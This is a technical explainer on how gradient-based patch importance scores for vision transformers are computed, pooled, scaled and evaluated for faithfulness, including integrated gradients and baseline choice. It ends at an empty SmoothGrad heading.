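# Gradient-based patch importance scores in vision transformers, and how far to trust them

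## Vision transformers, gradients and what an explanation should do

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. It usually serves as a classifier, taking an image such as a photograph or a scan and producing one number per class. A patch importance score is a number that represents how much one patch mattered to the output for one class. Colouring each patch's position in the image by its score produces an attribution map, which is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture.

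Gradient-based scores use the derivative of the classifier's output. A large part of their appeal is that they need no retraining and take little more computation than running the classifier. Researchers use the resulting maps to debug classifiers, to look for bias and, more ambitiously, to support claims that a classifier relies on the right part of an image. How strongly a map supports such a claim depends a good deal on how information travels from the patches to the output.

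### From pixels to a class score

The standard design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Its ViT-B/16 model is the "Base" size, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, and uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

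One learned matrix, the same for every patch, turns each list into a vector of 768 numbers. (The two lengths match by coincidence in ViT-Base. ViT-Large turns the same 768 numbers into 1,024.) The network then adds a second learned vector that depends only on where the patch sits in the grid. Without it, attention would treat the patches as an unordered set. These position vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, but by the end neighbouring patches have similar ones. The sum of the two vectors is the patch embedding, although Dosovitskiy and colleagues use that name for the vector before the position is added, which can cause confusion when comparing code with papers.

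One more vector joins the 196: the class token, written [CLS], which starts out the same for every image and corresponds to no patch. The sequence now has 197 tokens, and it passes through 12 identical-looking blocks, each with its own weights. With z for the whole set of tokens, one block computes

z′ = z + Attention(LayerNorm(z))

z″ = z′ + Feedforward(LayerNorm(z′))

LayerNorm and the feedforward part both process each token separately. LayerNorm shifts and rescales the token's 768 numbers to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. The feedforward part expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth nonlinear function, and reduces them back to 768. The "z +" in each line is the residual addition, which makes a token at the end of the network the sum of its original embedding and 24 successive updates.

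Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. It runs in 12 parallel copies, called heads. In each head, every token has a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by √64, measures how well the two match. Softmax turns a token's 197 match scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output for that token is the weighted sum of all 197 values. Each head therefore produces a 197 by 197 matrix of attention weights. The block joins the outputs of the 12 heads and multiplies the result by one more matrix before the addition.

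After the last block, a final LayerNorm and a linear layer turn the class token into class scores (1,000 for a model trained on the ImageNet photograph collection), which softmax can convert into probabilities. Because the scores are computed from the class token alone, a patch can affect them only through attention. The class token can attend to the patch's token directly, or to another patch's token that has already attended to it. Some heads spread their attention over most of the image even in the lowest layers, so patch tokens can take in information from distant patches early in the network.

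Nothing uses the 196 patch tokens that leave the last block, so the gradient of the class score with respect to them is exactly zero, and a map computed from it is empty. Most vision transformer classifiers work this way, but Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) point out in *The Explainability Illusion* that some do not. The ready-made classification head of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels, uses both the class token and the average of the last layer's patch tokens. The original SigLIP image encoders, which learn to match pictures with captions, have no class token. It therefore helps to check which kind of model one has before computing anything.

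### The gradient at a patch embedding

A gradient lists, for each number that goes into a function, how fast the output changes when that number alone moves by a tiny amount. Here the function is the class score S, and the input of interest is the embedding eᵢ of patch i. The gradient gᵢ = ∂S/∂eᵢ is a vector of 768 numbers, and for a small change δ to the embedding,

S(eᵢ + δ) ≈ S(eᵢ) + gᵢ · δ

with the class token and the other 195 patch embeddings held fixed. If the fifth entry of gᵢ is 2, then adding 0.01 to the fifth number of the embedding raises the class score by about 0.02. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, delivers the gradients for all 196 patches in a single backward pass. It works from the class score towards the input, one layer at a time, and can stop at any layer on the way. Stopping at the patch embeddings leaves one vector per patch, whereas going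 on to the pixels would leave one number per colour value.

The reasoning behind using gradients as explanations goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure its pixel's importance. Close to a given image, a weighted sum approximates the score of a deep network, and the gradient supplies the weights. Where the gradient is large, a very small change to the pixel changes the score a lot.

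The approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only for small changes to a patch's embedding, and covering the patch is a large change. In larger models, the gradient can also point in directions that no change to the pixels could produce. ViT-Large, for example, uses a linear map to turn a patch's 768 pixel values into a 1,024-dimensional embedding, and a linear map cannot fill a space with more dimensions than its input.

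Simonyan and colleagues used the class score rather than the softmax probability. When they generated images to maximise a class, the probability could rise simply because the scores of other classes fell. The gradient of the probability also mixes changes in the class's own score with changes in the others, which makes it harder to tell what a patch contributed to that class.

The 768 numbers for each patch still have to be reduced to one score, and different ways of doing this give different results. The software then arranges the 196 scores row by row on the 14 by 14 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values for display. The smooth contours of the heatmap come from the enlargement, since the method produces only one score for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. If the rescaling stretches each map to fill the full colour range, the brightest patch has the highest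 score in that image, but that score may still be small.

### How the methods developed

Simonyan and colleagues drew their maps for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), an older kind of image classifier that slides small learned filters across the picture. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and judged the maps partly by how well they located objects, which tests agreement with the picture's content more than with the classifier's workings. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) used the gradient at the last convolutional layer, instead of at the pixels, to weight that layer's feature channels. The maps were coarser but specific to a class. Vision transformers arrived in 2020 without convolutional layers, and a common practice was to display their attention weights instead. These came either from one layer or from several layers combined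 by attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema had proposed for language models. Rollout gives the same map for every class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) made the maps class-specific again by combining gradients with a relevance score passed backward through every layer. Their follow-up, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), replaced the relevance score with the attention weights themselves, which simplified the method and extended it to models that handle images and text together. By August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues had compared 13 methods in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) and found that rankings from CNNs do not reliably carry over to transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 175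 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, most of which do not fully explain how they adapted it.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A radiologist may be satisfied with an attribution map that is brightest on the tumour in a scan the classifier labels malignant. If the classifier makes the same prediction when the tumour is covered, the map is plausible but, on this evidence, not faithful.

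Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. For patch scores, a narrower working definition of faithfulness is agreement between the scores and the real effect of the patches on the output. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language models, but their argument against asking people to judge faithfulness also applies to images. Anyone who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A radiologist's approval of a heatmap therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, because people will act on it.

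*endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) measured something similar to the tumour example in colonoscopy. It compared five heatmap methods for a CNN on 1,000 images of polyps. Eigen-CAM, which uses no gradients and ignores the class, produced the maps that overlapped best with the polyp outlines. Yet replacing the top fifth of its highlighted pixels with a neutral colour raised the polyp score by 0.19 on average, whereas removing an equal area chosen at random lowered it by 0.56.

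Part of this probably comes from the classifier. Nearly all the polyps in its training set had been lifted and dyed, but the 1,000 test polyps had not, and the classifier gave only 172 of them a score of 0.90 or more. On those 172 images, removing the highlighted area did lower the score, by 1.69, but random removal lowered it by 1.91. So even there, the map's good overlap with the polyp didn't show that it had found what the classifier depended on.

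Classifiers trained on chest X-rays can come to rely on something other than the obvious region. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained CNNs on full X-rays for five conditions, including pneumonia. For every condition, the networks did better on images with the lungs blanked out than on images that showed only the lungs. This is partly to be expected, because an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs, and blanking out the lungs along their exact edge leaves their shape visible. But networks trained and run on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A heatmap centred on the lungs would reassure a doctor, but one that highlighted the margins might describe such a network more accurately, even though it would look wrong.

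A classifier may use the tumour even if covering it leaves the prediction unchanged. The scan may contain a second sign of disease, and either sign may be enough on its own to produce the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmaps rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, which two interchangeable signs violate. They also expect that no method will be faithful on every input, and recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

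Testing whether an importance map is faithful requires changing the image. The deletion test removes patches in order from highest score to lowest and records how fast the prediction weakens. If the map is faithful, the prediction should weaken clearly faster than it does under the random baseline, where patches are removed in random order.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they show, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse. Across the test set, however, Grad-CAM tied with one other method for the best area under the confidence curve, at 0.336, where lower is better. The weakest method scored 0.447, and random order scored 0.512. Someone choosing among the maps by eye could easily have passed over Grad-CAM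 despite its score. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not hold for a stronger one.

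## From a class score to one number per patch

Making an attribution map takes a forward pass, a backward pass and a few lines of arithmetic. For a ViT-B/16, an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a class c, the procedure is:

```
e = embed(image)                 # class token and 196 patch embeddings
s = classifier(e)                # one score per class
t = s[c]                         # or softmax(s)[c], or s[c] - s[d]
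g = gradient of t at e           # one backward pass
drop the class token from e and g
r[i] = pool(g[i], e[i])          # one number for each patch i
r = scale(r)
draw r as a 14 by 14 grid, enlarged to 224 by 224
```

The class token also has a gradient but no position on the patch grid, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) likewise discards it for ViT-B/16. Some models have other tokens to drop. Wall and colleagues mention DeiT, a vision transformer with a second special token for learning from a teacher network.

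The lines that define t, pool and scale each leave a choice open, and any of them can change which patch looks most important.

### Which output to explain

The simplest target is the class score s_c. Its gradient shows what would raise the score for class c, but not how the same change would affect other classes. Suppose a patch of grey fur in a photo of a husky raises the scores for "husky" and "malamute" equally. The gradient of the husky score marks the fur as important, although it doesn't help the classifier choose between the two breeds. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, object to single-class explanations because features that matter for one class may matter just as much for others.

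Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that two classifiers can give identical predictions on every image and still have completely different class-score maps. Adding the same function h of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But it changes the gradient of each class score by ∇h, which can be anything.

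A class-score map can contain influences that have no bearing on the prediction, and the map doesn't show which ones they are. Srinivas and Fleuret go further and conclude that the gradient of a single class score is meaningless on its own. This seems too strong for a study of one particular network, and they also note that the gradients of ordinary trained networks are far from arbitrary.

Explaining the difference between two class scores, s_c − s_d, removes this problem because anything added to both scores cancels. The fur patch gets a gradient of zero. A positive signed score now means that the patch favours c over d, by raising s_c, lowering s_d, or both. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this target to explain why a classifier prefers one class to another, although it scores learned visual concepts instead of patches. The drawback is that someone has to choose d. For a misclassified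 image, the natural choice is to compare the predicted class with the correct one.

The gradient of the difference s_c − s_d is ∇s_c − ∇s_d. If the pooling uses lengths, the subtraction has to come first. Two long gradients that are nearly equal have a short difference, while two equally long gradients that point in opposite directions have a difference twice as long as either one. Subtracting one map of lengths from the other would give about zero in both cases.

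The third possible target is the probability, p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k), where the sum runs over all classes. Its gradient is easiest to find through the logarithm:

log p_c = s_c − log Σ_k exp(s_k)

∇log p_c = ∇s_c − Σ_k p_k ∇s_k

Since ∇p_c = p_c ∇log p_c, it follows that

∇p_c = p_c (∇s_c − Σ_k p_k ∇s_k)

The sum includes class c itself. Because the probabilities add up to one, the same expression can be written as

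∇p_c = p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (∇s_c − ∇s_k)

So the gradient of a class's probability is a weighted sum of the gradients of the differences between its score and each rival's, with larger weights for more likely rivals. Adding the same function to every class score doesn't change this gradient either.

The weights p_k of the rivals add up to 1 − p_c, so the gradient shrinks to zero as p_c approaches 1. With two classes, it is exactly p_c(1 − p_c) times the gradient of the score difference. That factor is 0.25 when p_c is 0.5, about 0.01 when p_c is 0.99, and about 0.0001 when p_c is 0.9999. The classifier may depend on the patches just as heavily at 0.9999, but the probability can hardly rise any further, and small changes to the embeddings hardly lower it.

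The shrinking factor is the same for every patch within an image, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It does affect comparisons across images, because the images classified with the most confidence will seem to have no important patches. Using log p_c helps when p_c is small, since it removes the factor p_c from the gradient, but the gradient still vanishes as p_c nears 1.

The choice of target affects the results in practice. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. In one, they nudged the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the direction of different gradients, for nine networks. Following the class-score gradient raised the class score. Following the gradient of the probability, or of the difference from the strongest rival, raised the probability and the accuracy. They acknowledge that this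 is hardly surprising, since a gradient points in the direction that raises its target.

Their second experiment is more informative. It used a CNN that classifies bird species, and only images for which the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. The runner-up's average share of the top two classes' combined probability was 0.288. They then made Grad-CAM maps for the runner-up and blurred everything except the regions marked as evidence for that class. The runner-up's share rose to 0.461 with maps based on the class score, and to 0.759 with maps based on the probability.

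On images without a serious rival, the advantage disappeared. Keeping the regions that favoured the top class left it with a share of 0.981 using the class score and 0.979 using the probability. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that when many weak rivals split the remaining probability, their gradients largely cancel out, leaving little to subtract from ∇s_c. They saw a similar pattern by eye on a ViT-B/16 they had fine-tuned on food photographs. In maps that combined attention with gradients, switching to the probability sharpened the contrast between pad thai and rice when the two were about equally likely, but changed little when one class dominated.

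*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise reports that the gap between explaining scores and explaining probabilities narrows as the number of classes grows, perhaps for the same reason.

The class score is a reasonable default for asking what supports a class. The difference between two class scores is a more direct way to ask why the classifier chose c and not d. The probability is most useful when several classes are in close competition, and anyone who uses it should report p_c next to the map. Papers make different choices. For example, *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) defines its methods for any output of the model and uses a class probability as the illustration.

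### Turning 768 numbers into one

Whatever the target, the backward pass leaves each patch with a gradient g of 768 numbers, next to its embedding e. Three ways of pooling them are common:

- length: ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₇₆₈²)
- mean: (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₇₆₈) / 768
- gradient × embedding: g · e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g₇₆₈e₇₆₈

They can disagree completely. Here are three patches with embeddings of only two numbers:

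| Patch | Embedding | Gradient | Length | Mean | Gradient × embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | **4.24** | 0 | 0 |
| B | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | **3** |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | **2** | 2 |

Length ranks patch A first, the mean ranks C first, and gradient × embedding ranks B first. All three columns are correct, and the rankings differ because each column measures something different.

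The gradient's length measures sensitivity. If a patch's embedding moves by a tiny distance ε in the most effective direction, the class score rises by about ε‖g‖. Patch A is the most sensitive, but a length is never negative, so it can't show whether the patch's current content counts for or against the class.

The mean of the gradient's entries measures how the class score changes when the same small number is added to every entry of the patch's embedding. In a standard vision transformer, this mean is always zero. LayerNorm subtracts each token's own mean, so adding 0.01 to all 768 entries doesn't change the inputs to the attention or feedforward steps. The residual additions carry the extra 0.01 forward only in that patch's token, so it never reaches the class token. The class score therefore stays the same, which means the gradient's entries sum to zero.

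Patches B and C therefore could not occur in such a network, and a map of mean gradients at the patch embeddings contains only rounding error, which a program will still scale to the full colour range. The same is true at the input of any later block, but not at the output of a LayerNorm or in models that use a different kind of normalisation.

Gradient × embedding estimates how much a patch contributes to the class score. By the linear approximation, replacing the patch's embedding with zeros would lower the score by about g · e. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) use the same product at a later layer in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, and point out that it would be exact only if the score depended linearly on the token. Patch A scores zero because its two entries contribute 3 and −3. Patch B has the smallest gradient of the three but ranks first because its embedding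 is the largest.

There are many variants. Simonyan and colleagues, who worked with pixels, took the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels. *There and Back Again* (2020) starts from the separate products g₁e₁, g₂e₂ and so on, and compares their sum, in which positive and negative products can cancel, with the Euclidean length of the list. For patch A the products are 3 and −3, so the sum is 0 but the length is 4.24, and ranking by length puts A first again.

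Some choices also make it easier to score a region of several patches. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the sum of absolute values and the squared length both add up across tokens. The plain length doesn't add up, because if two patches have gradients of length 3 and 4, the gradient for the pair has length 5, not 7. The squared lengths do, since 9 + 16 = 25. Gradient × embedding also adds up across tokens.

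Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, warn that these poolings can contradict each other even though they start from the same gradient. The best measurement of how much this matters comes from text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial marker words into film reviews and online comments so that the markers alone determined the correct label, and trained BERT, a transformer for text, on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples. It classified almost every altered example correctly, while a copy trained only on ordinary text did no better than chance on them. The first model must therefore have been using the markers, so a faithful method should rank them at the top.

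Across nine combinations of dataset and type of marker, the length of the gradient put the right words at the top 87% to 100% of the time. Gradient × embedding managed 29% to 59%, and the mean 34% to 46%. (BERT also applies LayerNorm to its embeddings, so the mean may have been close to pure rounding error there too, depending on exactly where they took the gradient.)

This seems to favor the length strongly, but the result was very different for an LSTM, an older kind of text network that reads one word after another. There, gradient × embedding found a single marker word every time, while the length did so only 37% of the time on one of the three datasets. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Vision transformers also have residual connections, which is some reason to expect the length to do well on them, but an inserted marker word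 is a much cleaner signal than a patch of a photograph. The test also measures only whether a method finds the words that matter, not whether it gets their sign right in a text with evidence on both sides.

Bastings and colleagues found that taking the gradient of the probability instead of the class score made little difference to any of these three poolings. This probably doesn't carry over to a classifier with 1,000 classes. Their tasks had two labels, and they computed the probability from a single score with a sigmoid function, so the two gradients differ only by one positive factor for the whole text, which can't change the ranking of its words.

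### Pixels, bias and position

Code that multiplies the gradient by "the input" may mean the patch embedding or the pixels, and these give different scores. Write x for the list of 768 pixel values in a patch, E for the learned matrix that turns it into an embedding, b for the constant vector (the bias) that this step usually adds, and p for the position vector. Then

e = Ex + b + p

A small change dx to the pixels changes the embedding by E dx, and therefore changes the class score by g · (E dx) = (Eᵀg) · dx, where Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped. The gradient with respect to the pixels is thus Eᵀg. Multiplying it by the pixels gives

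(Eᵀg) · x = g · (Ex) = g · (e − b − p)

Gradient × pixels therefore equals gradient × embedding minus g · b and g · p, where b is the bias and p is the position vector. The bias is the same for every patch of every image, and neither vector depends on what the patch shows.

The bias and position terms can be large. Patch B has gradient (1, 1) and embedding (2, 1). If b = (0.2, 0) and p = (1.5, 0.5), the pixels supply only (0.3, 0.5) of the embedding. Gradient × embedding is still 3, but the position contributes 2 of that and the bias 0.2, so gradient × pixels is 0.8.

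The better version depends on what the score is supposed to predict. Painting over a patch changes its pixels but leaves b and p in place, so an estimate of that effect shouldn't include the position term. Removing the whole token also removes its position vector, so an estimate of that effect should include the term.

A weakness of gradient × pixels is that its scores depend on which colour zero represents. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero is black, and a completely black patch always scores zero, even when its blackness is evidence for the class. If the preprocessing subtracts an average colour, a patch of that colour scores zero instead.

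In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits shifted to values from −1 to 0, changing only the first layer's bias to cancel the shift. The two networks make the same prediction for every digit and have the same gradients, but their gradient × pixels maps differ. By shifting the input by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, they could make the checkerboard appear in the map.

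Gradient × embedding passes this test. If the bias absorbs a shift in the pixels, the embedding stays the same, and so does its product with the gradient. But the method has its own reference point, the all-zero embedding, which may not correspond to any patch a camera could produce.

Choosing an explicit reference patch x′, such as a blurred or average-coloured one, settles the matter. If e′ is the embedding of x′ at the same position, then e − e′ = E(x − x′), because the bias and the position cancel. It follows that

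g · (e − e′) = (Eᵀg) · (x − x′)

and the embedding and pixel versions agree exactly. The score now estimates the effect of swapping in the reference patch, which is also something one can try. It is still a linear estimate for a large change. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the path from the reference to the image, tries to improve on this.

No such identity holds for the gradient's length. ‖Eᵀg‖ measures sensitivity to the pixels and ‖g‖ measures sensitivity to the embedding. The two can rank patches differently because E stretches some directions more than others. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the pixel version in a model that handles images and text. For each image token, it takes the gradient of a log probability with respect to all the pixels behind that token and computes its length. It describes such maps as often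 noisy and poorly aligned with meaningful regions. In a method section, "gradient norm" alone could mean either length.

### What scaling and colour can hide

Before drawing the map, most software rescales the scores so that they run from 0 to 1. The usual formula, which Wall and colleagues give for Grad-CAM maps on vision transformers, is min-max scaling:

r′ = (r − min r) / (max r − min r)

Suppose three patches score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. Min-max scaling turns these into 1, 0.5 and 0, so the first patch gets the hottest colour and the last gets the coldest. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 produce the same picture, so a viewer can't tell whether the classifier relies on one patch or treats all three nearly alike.

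Min-max scaling can also hide real differences between patches. It uses only the two extreme values, as *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) points out, so one patch with a score of 100 will push patches that score between 0 and 5 into the bottom twentieth of the colour range.

Scaling each image separately also rules out comparisons between images. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) scales all of a method's averaged maps by one common factor, so that equal colours stand for equal values. This works less well for individual images whose scores differ by a factor of a thousand. Printing the original minimum and maximum next to each map is easy and solves most of the problem.

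Min-max scaling also hides which scores were zero or negative. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do scores of 4, 2 and 0, even though the last patch counts against the class in the first set and has no effect in the second. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead keeps zero at zero, so a colour scale with white at zero can show evidence for the class in one colour and evidence against it in another. Brocki and colleagues draw their maps in orange and blue, though they still scale each map separately.

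Many methods discard the sign before this stage. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, define their plain gradient map as the absolute value of the gradient. If three patches have signed scores of 3, −3 and 0, taking absolute values gives 3, 3 and 0, so evidence against the class looks the same as evidence for it. Setting negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does, gives 3, 0 and 0, so the patch that counts against the class looks irrelevant. The −3 may be the most useful score for someone trying to find out why a classifier was wrong.

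Such choices can make a published figure impossible to reproduce. Eriksson and colleagues obtained numbers close to Wang and Wang's, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas. In every example they selected, the ordinary Grad-CAM map was more negative than positive, while Wang and Wang had reported the reverse. They suspect that the drawing procedure differed, but could not confirm it because the original paper doesn't describe that procedure in detail.

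Even with the sign kept, a score of zero is ambiguous. Patch A's gradient × embedding is zero because 3 and −3 cancel, but a patch with no gradient would also score zero. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining video classifiers, has the same problem when it adds contributions from different blocks of the network. It computes an agreement ratio, which is the size of the signed sum divided by the sum of the contributions' sizes. This ratio would be 0/6 = 0 for patch A and 3/3 = 1 for patch B, whose contributions are 2 and 1.

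*READ* multiplies each score by the square of this ratio, which dims the places where contributions conflict and makes the maps sparser. This helps if the aim is a clean map, but it hides the conflict even more. A second map showing the sum of the contributions' sizes is better for finding patches like A, because A would score 6 and an irrelevant patch would still score 0.

Scores can also cancel when they are averaged over many images. If a patch position, or a concept such as "striped fur", favours a class in half of the images and counts against it in the other half, its average score will be close to zero. *Contrastive Concept Importance* defines both a signed average and an average of absolute values. A feature with a small signed average and a large absolute one strongly affects the classifier's output, but in a direction that changes from image to image.

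## What a gradient score measures, and where it misses evidence

Gradient × embedding takes the linear approximation S(e + δ) ≈ S(e) + g · δ, which is meant for small changes, and applies it to a large one. Setting δ = −e turns the patch's embedding into zeros, so S(0) ≈ S(e) − g · e, and therefore

S(e) − S(0) ≈ g · e

Here S(0) is the class score with this patch's embedding set to zero and all other tokens unchanged. The left side is the actual drop in the score, and the right side is gradient × embedding. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also describes this product as a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting an input to zero.

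Taylor's theorem also gives the error:

S(e) − S(0) = g · e − ½ eᵀHe

H is the matrix of second derivatives of S at some point between zero and e, so the error depends on how much S curves between them. Suppose the embedding is a single number. If S = e² and e = 3, the gradient is 6 and the estimate is 18, but the real drop is 9. If S = √e and e = 9, the gradient is 1/6 and the estimate is 1.5, but the real drop is 3. The estimate is too high when the score's rise speeds up as e grows, and too low when it slows down.

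The estimate is exact for every embedding only if the model is linear. To see this, let h(t) = S(te) − S(0) be the change in score from its value at zero, along the line through e. If the estimate is always exact, then h(t) = t h′(t), and the only solutions are straight lines, h(t) = ct. A smooth function that is straight along every line through zero is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. A vision transformer is far from linear, and Mehri and colleagues trace part of the error to its LayerNorm, attention and activation steps.

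### Slope and contribution

An input's "importance" can mean how strongly the score responds to a small change in it, or how much it contributes to the score. The two can differ even in a linear model. Suppose the score is 5a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 3. The slope for a is five times the slope for b, but a contributes only 0.5 to the score, while b contributes 3. The gradient's length measures slope. Gradient × embedding is meant to measure contribution, but it uses only the slope at one point.

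That attempt can fail completely when the score levels off. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

at the point (1, 1). The sum is 2, well past the point where f stops rising, so both gradients are zero, and so are both products of gradient and input. Setting either input to zero leaves f at 1. Setting both to zero brings it down to 0, so together they supply the whole output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network that computes this function in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to illustrate the problem, which they call saturation.

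The same thing happens with the scan that has two signs of disease, either of which is enough for the diagnosis. Covering one sign at a time fails in the same way as the gradient, so the problem isn't specific to gradients. A score of zero is correct in the sense that the classifier doesn't need x₁ as long as x₂ is there, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know where the output came from.

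### Integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose averaging the gradient over a path that starts from an uninformative input, the baseline. If e′ is the full set of patch embeddings for the baseline image, the score for patch i is

IGᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(e′ + α(e − e′)) dα

The mixture e′ + α(e − e′) moves in a straight line from the baseline at α = 0 to the image at α = 1, with all patches changing together. In the saturation example with baseline (0, 0), the path is (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each averages 0.5 along the path, and each input gets a score of 0.5.

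These scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This always happens. As α increases, S changes at a rate of Σᵢ (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · gᵢ, and integrating that rate over the path gives the total change:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = S(e) − S(e′)

This property is called completeness, and it also provides a test of the computation, because software approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. With five evenly spaced steps in the saturation example, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradient is nonzero only at the first two. Each input then gets 0.4, so the total is 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

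Each step of integrated gradients requires a forward and a backward pass, so the 50 steps that Mehri and colleagues use take about 50 times as much compute as gradient × embedding. The extra compute may not improve the scores, since integrated gradients did no better on average than gradient × input in their deletion tests on a ViT-Base.

Scores can add up to the correct total and still be divided badly among the inputs. If the path in the saturation example raises x₁ to 1 first and x₂ afterwards, x₁ gets the full score of 1 and x₂ gets nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. That is a good reason to prefer it to other paths, but some complete methods don't use a single path. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because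 x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs can be switched on, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

### Choosing the baseline image

Changing the baseline changes what the scores have to add up to. For the saturation example at (1, 1):

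| Baseline | f at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the baseline already produces the full output, so there is nothing left to explain.

The same thing happens with images. With a black baseline, a black ball on a white background gets a score of zero, because eᵢ − e′ᵢ is zero for every patch that is entirely black. With a white baseline, the ball gets the whole score. A blurred baseline keeps the image's colours and large shapes, so if the classifier still recognises the ball, the scores will add up to very little.

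Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline and recommend that any baseline have a score near zero and carry no signal. A near-zero score isn't enough because someone could alter a photo of a microscope very slightly so that its "elephant" score is zero. With that photo as the baseline, the map would partly reflect the microscope. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they sometimes average the scores over several baselines made by shuffling the input. Averaging over several baselines is a reasonable precaution for photographs too, though it multiplies the computation.

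Integrated gradients maps can also depend on whether the baseline is numerically zero or a black image. In the experiment with digits encoded from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 0, Kindermans and colleagues found that the maps for the two equivalent networks differed when both used a numerically zero baseline but agreed when both used a black image.

If the baseline is a real image, integrating over pixels gives the same patch scores as integrating over patch embeddings. The embedding step is linear apart from constants that cancel, so a straight line between two images is also a straight line between their embeddings, and the pixel scores within a patch add up to exactly the patch's embedding score. An all-zero embedding baseline doesn't correspond to any image. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it for text by noting that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, but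 a patch embedding includes a position vector that stays the same whatever the patch contains.

### SmoothGrad

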